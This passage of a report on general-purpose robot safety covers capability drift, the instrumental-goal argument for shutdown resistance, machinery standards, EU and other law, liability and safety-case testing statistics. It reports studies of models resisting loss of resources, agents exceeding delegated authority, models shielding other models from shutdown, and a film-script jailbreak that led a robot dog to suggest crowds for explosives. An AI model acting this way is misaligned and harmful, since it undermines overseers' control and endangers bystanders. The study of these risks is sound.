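There is less evidence about acquiring resources. In SurvAIval, resistance was most common in decisions about giving up access or computing power, at 69 per cent of episodes, but keeping a resource is different from seeking a new one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of self-preservation and found that neither tested whether models acquire resources. A robot that drives to its charger is not evidence either, because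 makers design robots to do that.

### Longer tasks, memory and teams of robots

A model told to pick up a cup has little to decide, but one told to "get the house ready for guests" has to choose the rooms, the order, what counts as rubbish and when to stop. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of including something unrequested, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action is about 10 per cent for a ten-step job and 63 per cent for a hundred-step job.

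*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies the same pattern in software agents. The more intermediate decisions an agent makes alone, the more chances it has to exceed the request. In 261 of the paper's 695 cases, the agent went beyond what the user believed they had delegated.

Somebody or something must also decide when each step is over. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares three ways for a planner to regain control from a VLA: after a fixed interval, when a separate detector reports success, or after a time the planner predicts. The planner's predictions worked worst, probably because the time a VLA takes varies. A robot can therefore continue after its task is complete, without any motive to do so, because its planner overestimated the time needed.

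Memory lets a robot pursue a goal for longer. *MEM* (2026) combines a short memory of recent video with a longer one in words. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the planner keeps a running written summary of the job and gives the VLA only the current subtask. Such a summary helps the robot avoid skipping steps, but the model selects which facts stay in it. If the summary lost an early request to leave the study alone, the robot might clean that room an hour later.

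When robots work together, one robot's output can become another's instruction. If an owner asks a robot to prepare a room, its planner may send a second robot to move the furniture, although no person chose that task or checked whether the second robot was suitable. Something similar already happens with software agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found 42 instances of agents exceeding their authority when they passed work to other agents, though that was only 0.6 per cent of its sample.

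Permission is also harder to withdraw once one robot has passed work to another. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a scheduled trigger can still start an action when every program in a system is idle. If an owner stops the first robot, the second may therefore still move furniture that evening, unless the system also cancels every request the first robot sent.

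Robots might also work together against an instruction. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) includes collusion among its risks and notes that robots could communicate through gestures as well as text. So far this is mostly a prediction. The nearest evidence is a study by Potter and colleagues at Berkeley, in which language models protected other models from shutdown. A summary from Duke University suggests that training against causing harm may have generalized too broadly, so that the models treated deleting a partner model as a harm. If so, a robot with no interest in its own survival could still obstruct the shutdown of a faulty robot.

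### The instrumental-goal argument

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The argument that robots will come to resist shutdown or gather resources has four premises:

1. The robot pursues a goal over time.
2. Continued operation and resources help with almost any goal.
3. The robot's model represents this fact and uses it to choose actions.
4. The robot has the means to act on it.

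A little arithmetic shows why the goal itself hardly matters. Let *U* be the value of the outcome, by the standard of the robot's goal, if the robot keeps running, and let *P* be the value if someone shuts it down. If interference lowers the chance of shutdown from *g* to *f*, the expected gain from interfering is

(*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*).

The gain is positive whenever *U* is larger than *P*, whether the goal is to guard a warehouse or fold towels. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a similar conclusion from six assumptions, one of which is that the agent is indifferent to the act of interfering itself.

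That assumption is open to challenge. If training gives the robot a penalty *k* for interfering, it interferes only when the gain exceeds *k*. Suppose a tidy room is worth 10, a half-tidy one is worth 4, and interference cuts the chance of shutdown from 90 to 10 per cent. The gain is then 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so a robot with a *k* of 5 would accept shutdown. Much of the training that teaches models to obey people can be seen as an attempt to make *k* large.

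In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection to the second premise. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so something that helps with one goal may not help with the whole set. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when asked. Thorstad is writing about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but the objection applies equally to a robot in a kitchen.

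| Premise | VLA alone | VLA with a language-model planner |
|---|---|---|
| A goal over time | No | Yes, at least until the job ends |
| Operation and resources help | Yes, for an unfinished task | Yes, unless accepting shutdown is also among its goals |
| The model represents this | No good evidence | Sometimes, judging by stated reasons such as unfinished work |
| The means to act | Movement only | Depends on its access to software, power and other machines |

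Sceptics have a good reply when a robot runs only a VLA, because current VLAs imitate short stretches of movement and have no lasting goals. π0.7 plans about a second at a time and has a memory of a few seconds. The unrequested tasks that Jang and colleagues observed also look more like habits than plans, since each model repeated certain tasks more than others, whether the instruction was blank or nonsense.

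It is weaker for a robot with a planner, which can keep the same goal through hundreds of calls to the VLA. Palisade's robot dog did not need a policy with lasting goals, because the language model kept the goal of patrolling. A model's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what drives it, but the experiments do show planners connecting shutdown with an unfinished task.

Robots still have limited means of taking actions that nobody asked for. Andon Labs considers low-level control, not planning, the main bottleneck in robots that combine the two. Capability drift would ease that bottleneck, because the planner gains new options whenever the control policy learns a skill such as opening a door or handling a plug. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* adds that an AI system that controls a capable robot, unlike one without a body, does not have to persuade a person to do physical work for it.

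Today's planners meet the premises most fully while they are in the middle of a job. In Google DeepMind's test, every model allowed shutdown once its task was complete. A robot with a standing duty, such as patrolling a warehouse or keeping a house tidy, never completes its task unless its maker divides the duty into jobs that end.

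## Intended use and foreseeable misuse in standards and law

Long before robots could follow commands in words, engineers worked out the limits of a machine maker's responsibility. The maker must make the machine safe for the use its instructions describe and for the mistakes and shortcuts that people predictably make. This rule works well for a saw or a conveyor but is harder to apply to a robot whose owner can ask it for almost anything.

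### The general method for machines

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), usually called ISO 12100, sets out the method on which more specific machine standards build. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. The standard defines two kinds of use:

- *Intended use* is use that follows the maker's instructions.
- *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour".

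Someone who lifts a running lawnmower to trim a hedge is misusing it. But people in a hurry take shortcuts like this, so the maker has to consider that misuse. The maker decides which tasks are in the set *D* by writing the manual, but its safety work also has to cover tasks outside *D*.

Some uses fit neither definition. Guidance from ÚNMZ, the Czech standards office, recognises additional uses that the maker did not describe but that nobody could fairly call misuse. Asking a tidying robot to water the plants would be an example. Many of a general robot's undeclared abilities probably belong in this group.

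ISO 12100 has the designer take five steps in order:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which they could reach a person.
3. Estimate each risk, which combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk.

In the fifth step, the designer first changes the machine itself, for example by fitting weaker motors. If that isn't enough, the designer adds guards or protective devices, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close. Instructions and warnings cover only the risk that remains. Design changes come first because they keep working whatever people do, while guards can fail and people ignore instructions.

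The standard counts only injury to people and damage to their health as harm, so it does not cover harm to pets or loss of property, such as a robot throwing away its owner's letters.

### A delayed revision

ISO has been trying to update the 2010 text. The second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), would require makers to validate any remote software update that could affect safety and to revise the instructions to match. Under the draft, anyone who makes a safety-relevant change to a machine, even a user, could count as its designer.

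The draft also excludes misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable, although designers would still have to consider cyber threats. Whether a maker had to consider the harmful tasks in the RoboHarm tests would therefore depend on the person's purpose. A maker could disregard an owner who orders a stabbing, but would have to consider one who innocently asks the robot to put two incompatible cleaning products in the same bucket.

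Actions that nobody asked for are harder to classify. The draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI among the causes of malfunction, along with broken parts and power failures. The VLAs that moved when given a blank instruction had no broken parts, their behaviour had not evolved since training, and nobody was misusing them. A maker would probably have to treat the problem as a design error, which the draft also lists.

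The second draft failed to win approval, and ISO opened a twelve-week vote on a third draft on 20 July 2026. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) shows that the third draft keeps both the definition of misuse and the reference to self-evolving AI. The European Commission had wanted the finished standard by 20 January 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy.

One dispute concerns "tolerable risk", the level at which a designer may stop reducing risk. One objection, given in a French presentation published by IBF Solutions (2026), is that the term is too vague and could encourage makers to accept risks they could have reduced. This objection is especially strong for general-purpose robots, because the maker could always have examined another task.

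### Standards for particular kinds of robot

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | General principles for all machinery | 2010 edition in force, revision delayed |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the installations built around them | Current edition dates from 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; the revision covers service robots generally | 2014 edition, with its replacement at the final-draft stage in mid-2026 |
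| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | In development |

ISO 10218 already deals with one kind of general-purpose machine, the industrial robot arm. An arm can weld, paint or stack boxes, and its maker often doesn't know which job a customer has in mind. Part 1 of the standard therefore covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool on the arm, the objects it handles and the fence around it. A specialist company called an integrator usually assembles the application and assesses its risks, but no integrator does this when an owner gives a home robot a new job.

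ISO 13482 is the standard that best fits delivery and household robots. Its revision covers service robots in homes and businesses but excludes industrial and medical ones, according to ISO's *Robotics*. For most hazards, the 2024 draft follows the usual order of design first, then safeguards, then information. It gives about eight pages to the robot's motion, including falls and collisions, and about one to "autonomous decisions and actions". Page counts are a crude measure, but *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) likewise found that most of the 121 studies it reviewed concentrated on physical safety, and that standards lagged behind the technology.

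Robots that must balance need their own standard because cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, can make them more dangerous. It stops a fixed arm but makes a standing humanoid fall over, possibly onto someone nearby. ISO 25785-1 is meant to address this for industrial robots, but a humanoid sold for homes would still come under ISO 13482. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months and considers the standards for this far from ready.

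### European law

Standards are voluntary, but European law gives makers a strong reason to follow them. A machine that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Those requirements will soon come from the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive.

The Regulation has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Their makers must assess any hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting people, an independent body must assess it before sale.

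The rule about the defined task could be the most direct legal limit on capability drift. If a maker defined its robot's task as tidying, it would have to stop the robot from doing anything else, and could not simply call other uses misuse. But it is unclear whether the rule covers most of today's robots. A VLA whose parameters stay fixed between updates does not evolve by itself on a narrow reading, though a broader reading would include any behaviour that comes from machine learning. The rule would also achieve little if the maker defined the task as broadly as "helping around the house".

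The Regulation defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change, made after sale, that the maker did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's legal duties for the affected machine or part. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

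A cleaning company that fine-tuned its robots to climb ladders could therefore legally become their manufacturer, while a hobbyist who did the same at home would not. A maker's own planned update falls outside the definition. A new skill might also fall outside it if the only way to make the skill safe is to improve the model's judgement, because the definition concerns guards, control systems, stability and strength. For example, teaching a robot to pour liquids could create serious chemical hazards without requiring measures in any of these areas.

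The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now applies to robots mostly indirectly. It places extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, which originally included AI that performs a safety function in a machine. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those requirements for machinery out of the AI Act to spare makers two overlapping assessments of the same product. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's separate duties for suppliers of general-purpose models remain.

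| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as those in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in other regulated products; deadline for the Commission's AI requirements for machinery |

The two dates in the AI Act are later than originally planned, as KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out. (KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation.)

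A robot sold in 2027 could be on the market for more than a year before the detailed AI requirements exist. Its maker would still have to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For makers of general-purpose robots, the state of science presumably includes published evidence that such robots attempt harmful tasks.

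Even the finished requirements may miss much of the problem, because they cover only AI that performs a safety function. A maker could argue that its person detector and force limiter perform safety functions but that the model choosing what to pick up does not. But ISO 12100 defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. If only the model's judgement keeps a robot from putting a battery in water, that judgement arguably meets the definition.

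### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The FCC's restriction on new foreign-made robots concerns supply chains and hacking, not the tasks a robot may perform. Employers have a general duty to protect staff from recognised serious hazards, and can voluntarily follow the national version of ISO 10218 to do so. For home robots, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall once a product proves dangerous. Much of the pressure on makers comes from the prospect of being sued after someone is hurt.

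On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, the public can comment from 3 to 9 December. The consultation is on the plan to write the standards, so the detailed requirements may change.

The proposed ethics standard covers robots that work closely with people, for example in elderly care and childcare. A robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, obtain confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. It would not be allowed to encourage users to become emotionally dependent on it. The standard also has detailed rules on personal data, including that the maker or operator must permanently erase it when scrapping the robot.

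None of these provisions limits which physical tasks a humanoid may attempt. The proposals on accountability are more relevant. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible, and that developers, makers and operators would each have defined duties. The other eight standards include ones on mechanical safety and data recording. The recording standard may matter more for capability drift, because an identifier on the robot's body won't show which model was controlling it at the time of an incident.

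A separate Chinese plan from August calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on capability testing, according to eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028* (2026). The capability-testing standards could naturally include tests of what a robot can do beyond what its maker declares, though it isn't clear that the ministry intends this.

### A tidying robot and a power drill

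Suppose a company sells a household robot for tidying. Its manual mentions toys, clothes and dishes. An owner who wants to put up a shelf hands the robot a cordless drill and tells it to make four holes in the wall.

The first step in ISO 12100 is to decide whether the maker should have foreseen this, and there is a strong case that it should have. Many homes contain a drill, and the robot accepts instructions in ordinary words. A tidying robot may have to pick up a drill to put it away, so holding one is part of its intended use and only pulling the trigger is new. The 2025 draft gives taking the "path of least resistance" as an example of predictable behaviour, and telling a robot to do a job takes very little effort. The draft also includes the behaviour of children, who might give the same instruction for fun.

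It would be a weak defence for the maker to say that its robot could not use a drill when tested, because a robot that pulls the trigger and then loses its grip is more dangerous than one that drills well. The maker has a better defence if the owner later connected an outside language model that made the attempt possible. Even then, a maker that deliberately let the robot accept such models could foresee that owners would use them.

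The hazards are fairly easy to identify. The drill could cut someone, catch hair or a sleeve, throw debris or hit an electric cable in the wall. Under the draft, a designer may compare a band saw for meat with one for wood, but must still assess the risks of the different material. Similarly, testing the robot with a sponge reveals little about the risks when it holds a drill.

Estimating the risk is harder because nobody has records of household robots using drills. The draft warns designers not to treat a lack of accidents as evidence of low risk. Rare requests still matter. If, hypothetically, 10,000 homes had the robot, one owner in 50 asked it to drill once a year, and one attempt in 20 ended with a running drill out of control, there would be ten dangerous events a year.

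Forbidding power tools in the manual would not be enough. Under the draft, information for users cannot replace safer design or safeguards, and the 2010 edition puts the measures in the same order. The maker would first have to consider a hand that can hold a drill but can't pull its trigger. Such a hand might also be unable to work a spray bottle, which many buyers would want the robot to do. The next option is a safeguard, such as software that recognises a power tool and lets the robot carry it only with the battery removed. Tests on RoboRisk of LEASH, the system of scene-based checks, suggest this is feasible, although its gates cannot review every movement.

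A written ban could properly cover the remaining cases, such as a tool that the software fails to recognise. But if the maker has done nothing else, the ban may count against it, because a ban on power tools is good evidence that the maker foresaw their use.

The draft also requires designers to consider whether people will be tempted to defeat a safeguard, particularly one that prevents a task. An owner who has watched the robot refuse to drill may tell it that the drill is a toy. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, describes a much worse version of this trick. His team presented its requests as dialogue for a film script, and a commercial robot dog then picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Under the draft, a maker could exclude that from the assessment as illegal misuse, but a white lie about a drill is ordinary, predictable behaviour.

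### The terms for Gemini Robotics ER 2

Model developers also restrict how their models may be used, mostly through their terms of use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the published description of the planner, tells users to "not use the Robotics Models for safety-critical applications or work". Its examples are healthcare, transport and other areas where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Users must also exercise discretion before using the model in commercial or public settings.

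It is unclear whether the ban applies to a robot using a drill in a private home. A home is not a hospital, but a malfunction during drilling could easily injure someone. On a broad reading, the ban would cover almost any robot strong enough to be useful near people. On a narrow reading, it would cover only places with formal safety procedures, which private homes do not have.

Another problem is that the ban applies to the developer, who accepts Google's terms when connecting the planner to the robot, and not to the owner, who may never have seen them. The developer could repeat the restriction in its own manual, but this would only add a second written prohibition, and the robot would still have no safeguard against drilling.

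Under ISO 12100, terms of use count as information for users, which is the last resort for reducing risk. Google DeepMind has also taken other measures, and the same document reports significant gains on tests of semantic safety and of following safety instructions. But the company doesn't control the motors, the force limits or the room where the robot works. A maker that builds a product on the planner therefore has to provide most of the physical protection, and cannot count the developer's ban as part of it.

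### Can the idea of misuse stretch to general robots?

Supporters of the existing approach can point out that it never required a complete list of tasks. A maker has to predict how people will behave, and their requests to a household robot are fairly easy to predict. They will ask it to cook, clean, carry and repair things, and look after children or pets.

The maker can also organise its assessment by hazard. A few groups, such as blades, heat, chemicals, electricity, heavy loads and contact with people, cover thousands of tasks. For example, one rule about hot liquids applies to tea, soup and a cooking pot. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* describes the concept as covering a product's expected use, which suits a robot whose buyers expect it to do more than its manual describes.

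Critics reply that the method requires defined limits on intended use before it can start. ISO 12100 defines a machine as an assembly of parts joined "for a specific application", and a general robot has no specific application. If the manual describes the robot as a helper for any household job, the maker has to make nearly every lawful request safe, because it counts as intended use. Nearly everything except tidying becomes misuse if the manual mentions only tidying, and the maker has to guess which kinds of misuse to assess.

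ISO's own guidance on machine learning supports the critics. According to the AI Standards Hub, the guidance covers systems that act within specific limits and excludes those designed to act beyond them with unpredictable effects. Barez adds that traffic laws and mapped roads define normal conditions for self-driving cars, but a kitchen has no equivalent.

The supporters are right about requests, because a maker can easily foresee the drill and most of the dangerous jobs that an owner might innocently give a robot. The concept also makes it harder for a maker to avoid responsibility by writing a narrow manual, because the 2025 draft requires the instructions to include uses that people can reasonably expect from the machine's name and description. A company that advertises a robot for "your chores" could not easily claim that it sold the robot only to pick up toys.

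The critics are right about what the robot does with a request. Considering "readily predictable human behaviour" does not help predict that a planner will open a fire door on its way to fetch a carton, or that a VLA will turn on a stove without an instruction. Assessing by hazard helps only if the robot recognises the hazard, and the RoboHarm results show that good models often fail to act on it. Barez proposes adding protection that works even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These measures would protect a bystander from the drill but do little for semantic safety, and a robot that helps someone out of bed has to enter that person's zone.

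### Who would be liable?

Suppose the drill slips and injures a visitor. One company built the robot, another trained its model, and the owner gave the instruction. Barez points out that product liability, warranty and consumer protection laws have not been tested in cases like this. Their general principles still suggest where responsibility would probably fall.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI models, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. To decide whether it was defective, a court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. A court can therefore take capability drift into account, even if the robot was safe when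 it left the factory.

The maker of the finished robot is normally liable for a defective model that it built in, and the model's developer can be liable as well. If both are liable, the visitor can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can settle their shares between themselves. A contract such as Google's terms may affect those shares, but it cannot remove the visitor's claim under the Directive.

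| What went wrong (all cases hypothetical) | Who would probably face the visitor's claim in Europe |
|---|---|
| A faulty joint made the hand drop the drill | The robot's maker, and the joint's supplier if the part was defective |
| The built-in model mistook a hand for the wall | The robot's maker and the model's developer |
| The robot worked as designed, but the maker relied on a written ban | The robot's maker, and perhaps the owner for carelessness |
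| The owner connected an outside model without the maker's consent | The owner, and perhaps the outside model's developer |

The last case depends on consent, because the Directive makes a maker responsible for components that it adds or allows others to add. According to the Directive's introductory text, merely making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. A maker of an open robot would therefore have some protection when owners attach new planners. That protection would be weaker if the maker presented a particular planner as part of the product, or if the robot itself lacked a safeguard that buyers could reasonably expect.

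The Directive leaves another gap for open models because it excludes free, open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. If a robot company builds such a model into its product, the company is liable for it. If the owner downloads the model instead, the visitor may have a claim only against the owner, who may not have the money or insurance to pay.

An owner's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes an injured visitor, though the visitor may also be able to sue the owner. If the owner is injured, a court can reduce or refuse compensation because the owner ignored a clear warning.

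American courts would decide most such cases under state law, which varies. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, a design defect claim depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design. A component supplier is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A developer that only sells access to a general model would be in a stronger position than one that helped a robot company adapt it.

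All of these rules require somebody to establish what happened, which could be difficult for an injured visitor. The same slip of the drill could come from a worn joint, a misread camera image, a poor plan or a badly worded instruction. Under the European Directive, courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A maker that kept no record of the instruction, the camera images or the model version would have trouble rebutting that presumption.

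## Safety cases for robots with an open-ended list of tasks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear and railway operators assemble this evidence in advance. A company that has to defend its robot in court will want similar evidence that the machine was safe.

Suppose a maker sells a robot that moves boxes from a shelf to a conveyor inside a fenced part of a warehouse. A very short safety case for it, with invented figures, might look like this:

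| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot has a hazardous failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 box moves |
| Context | A fenced cell with a flat, dry floor; sealed boxes of up to 15 kg; one software version; trained staff |
| Argument | Someone could be hurt by the moving robot, a falling box or a falling robot. The fence keeps people away from all of them, and the robot stops if anyone opens the gate |
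| Evidence | 3,000 test moves without a hazardous failure; tests of the gate switch; calculations of how far a box or the robot could fall |

A hazardous failure here is any event that could injure a person, such as an arm continuing to move after the gate opens. The context includes the robot's operational design domain, which means the stated conditions (places, tasks, speeds, people present) the maker designed it for.

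The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The 3,000 moves would be weak evidence if staff often climbed the fence, because nobody was inside it during the tests. A reviewer might also object that a box could contain a leaking battery, and the maker could respond by limiting the context to certain goods. After a few rounds of this, the case can become quite convincing, because the robot does the same job with similar objects all day.

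### When the robot accepts any instruction

Now suppose the maker removes the fence, connects a general model and lets workers ask for whatever they like.

The list of hazards is no longer complete. A worker might ask the robot to fetch a drum of solvent, wipe up an unknown liquid or prop open a fire door. Sinha and colleagues, who are roboticists at four American universities and NVIDIA, consider it infeasible to list every rule of common sense that a robot might break. They suggest sorting risks by their source:

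- *Contextual hazards* depend on the situation as well as the robot's movements. They range from collisions to handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old.
- *Misalignment* is behaviour that goes against people's values although the user meant no harm. A robot might fetch a bag of chips as asked but crush them.
- *Adversarial actors* are people who misuse the robot or attack its software, for example by editing a warning sign out of its camera images.

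The scheme is broader than the industrial hazard list, and includes offensive gestures and robots that merely feel unsafe to people around them. It helps a maker notice a missing kind of risk. But it can't replace the hazard list in a safety case, because nobody can test "contextual hazards" as a category and declare them resolved.

The operational design domain also loses much of its meaning when the robot's task is "does what workers ask," which rules out nothing, instead of a narrow one like "moves sealed boxes." The maker can still limit where the robot works and how fast it moves, but these conditions may not determine whether a task is safe. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. A domain that covered this task would have to include the maintenance schedule, which the robot can't see with its cameras.

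The 3,000 box moves remain good evidence about moving boxes, but they provide almost none about solvent drums.

### The number of trials

The figure of 3,000 comes from a short calculation. If a robot has a hazardous failure with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough trials that a robot with exactly that failure rate would get through them all only 5 per cent of the time:

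0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

A single hazardous failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Even a robot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one hazardous failure in 3,000 trials.

A target of 1 hazardous failure in 1,000 tasks is also not strict. A robot that did 20 tasks a day at that rate would have a hazardous failure about every 50 days, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would have 200 a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were small spills, but not if they were burns. Showing a rate below 1 in a million, however, takes about 3 million trials.

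For a general robot, the number of tasks multiplies the testing required. Forty skills can form 40⁴, or 2.56 million, sequences of four. If only 1 per cent are meaningful, 25,600 remain, and testing each one separately takes about 77 million trials. At five minutes a trial, one robot would need about 730 years of continuous work.

Even this many trials may be too few. If every one of the 25,600 sequences had a hazardous failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about 1,280 of them would pass by chance. To be 95 per cent confident about all the sequences at once, a tester would need roughly 13,000 trials of each, or 336 million in total.

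A maker can reduce the number of trials by making assumptions, but it then has to defend them in the safety case.

| Assumption | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Each meaningful sequence could have its own hidden danger | 77 million |
| Danger comes only from single skills or pairs of consecutive skills | 14 million |
| Danger comes only from single skills | 480,000 |
| The sequences fall into 50 groups, each with a uniform risk | 150,000 |
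| Only the average risk across customers' requests matters | 3,000 |

Skills that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. For example, a robot that can pick up, carry and pour a cleaning product could pour it into a bucket containing another one. A safety case for such a robot therefore can't assume that danger comes only from single skills. The assumption that similar tasks carry similar risk is more plausible. The risk may well be the same for lifting each of 20 kinds of sealed carton, and an engineer can test this by trying the most unusual one.

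Testing only a robot's average performance takes relatively few tests, because the sample size needed doesn't depend on the number of possible tasks. The tester can draw 3,000 requests at random from what customers really ask. But if one request in 10,000 is for something that always ends in a hazardous failure, there is a 74 per cent chance that the sample won't include it. The maker would also need to know what customers will ask for before selling them the robot, and the mix of requests would change as soon as customers discovered new abilities.

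### Better statistics and simulation

Testers can run far fewer trials if they stage the dangerous situations. Suppose a robot can hurt someone only when a person steps into its path, and this happens in 1 in 100 tasks. If the robot fails in fewer than 1 in 10 of those encounters, it will hurt someone in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks overall. Showing this takes 29 staged encounters without a failure, or 3,000 trials if the tester waits for people to step into the robot's path on their own. The conclusion depends on the 1 in 100 figure being accurate and on the robot having no other way to hurt someone.

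Simulated trials are cheaper than real ones and don't require anyone to stand next to an unproven robot. But their results can differ from real ones, so testers have to measure the difference. One method is to run the same trials in both settings, calculate the average gap between the results, and use it to correct the average from a much larger number of simulated runs. With the best weighting, each real trial is as informative as about five would be without simulation if simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, but only 1.3 if the correlation is 0.5. The method works best for common failures, because testers who see no hazardous failures in a few hundred real trials learn almost nothing about whether the simulator predicts such failures correctly.

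The simulations are becoming easier to build. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a general Google model that can reconstruct a scene as a simulation from a robot's camera feeds. A maker could in principle use such a tool to test its robot in a copy of each customer's home.

The data a simulator records matters as much as the number of runs it can do. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks simulated runs against eight families of safety rules and counts "unsafe successes", in which a robot completes the task but breaks a rule on the way. An ordinary success rate wouldn't separate these from safe runs. But the scenes contain no people, and the benchmark would need additional signals to measure closeness to people, heat damage or spilled liquid. These are some of the most important hazards in a kitchen, so even a perfect score would leave a large gap in a household robot's safety case.

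Sinha and colleagues argue that safety cases will have to rest on a mixture of question-and-answer tests, simulation and a limited number of carefully analysed hardware trials, because testing safety in the real world is itself dangerous, slow and expensive. They see the central challenge as making these tests trustworthy enough to support a safety claim. Makers can also change the robot, in broadly three ways, so that they have less to prove.

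### Restricting the tasks

The simplest strategy is to keep the list of tasks short. A robot with a fixed menu of 12 commands needs 36,000 trials to meet the 1-in-1,000 standard. At five minutes a trial, four robots could finish in about a month.

The best evidence for this strategy is that it already works in industry, where robots such as Agility's Digit repeat a few jobs inside guarded cells and so quickly build up a record. If a robot moved 100,000 totes under unchanged conditions without a hazardous failure, its owner could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such failures was below about 1 in 33,000 totes. Digit has moved that many totes, but the total doesn't show how many hazardous failures there were.

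If a menu of allowed tasks limits only what a worker can say, the planner may still add steps of its own, such as opening a fire door. The filter should therefore sit between the planner and the policy, and pass on only commands that the maker has tested. It should also be ordinary code, because a language model that decides whether "shift that container" counts as moving a box would itself need testing.

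*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that someone must also decide what a particular robot may do at a particular site. This makes sense, because carrying a box down a hospital corridor raises different safety issues from carrying one down a warehouse aisle. Approval for one site therefore doesn't automatically carry over to another.

The main objection is again commercial, since a short list of permitted tasks defeats the purpose of buying a general robot. For a home robot, the realistic version of this strategy is to block a few kinds of task, such as those involving blades or strong chemicals, and allow the rest.

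### Limits that don't depend on the model

A maker can instead accept that the model will sometimes be wrong, and limit how much harm any movement can do. Weak motors, padding and a speed limit work the same way whether the robot is folding a towel as asked or has misunderstood its instructions.

Some of the physics is simple. The energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision by three quarters. For the distance at which a robot must begin to stop, let *v*ₕ be a person's walking speed and *v*ᵣ the robot's speed. Let *t*₁ be the time the robot takes to react and *t*₂ the time it takes to brake steadily to a halt. If the two are moving towards each other, the robot needs at least

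(*v*ₕ × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)) + (*v*ᵣ × *t*₁) + (½ × *v*ᵣ × *t*₂).

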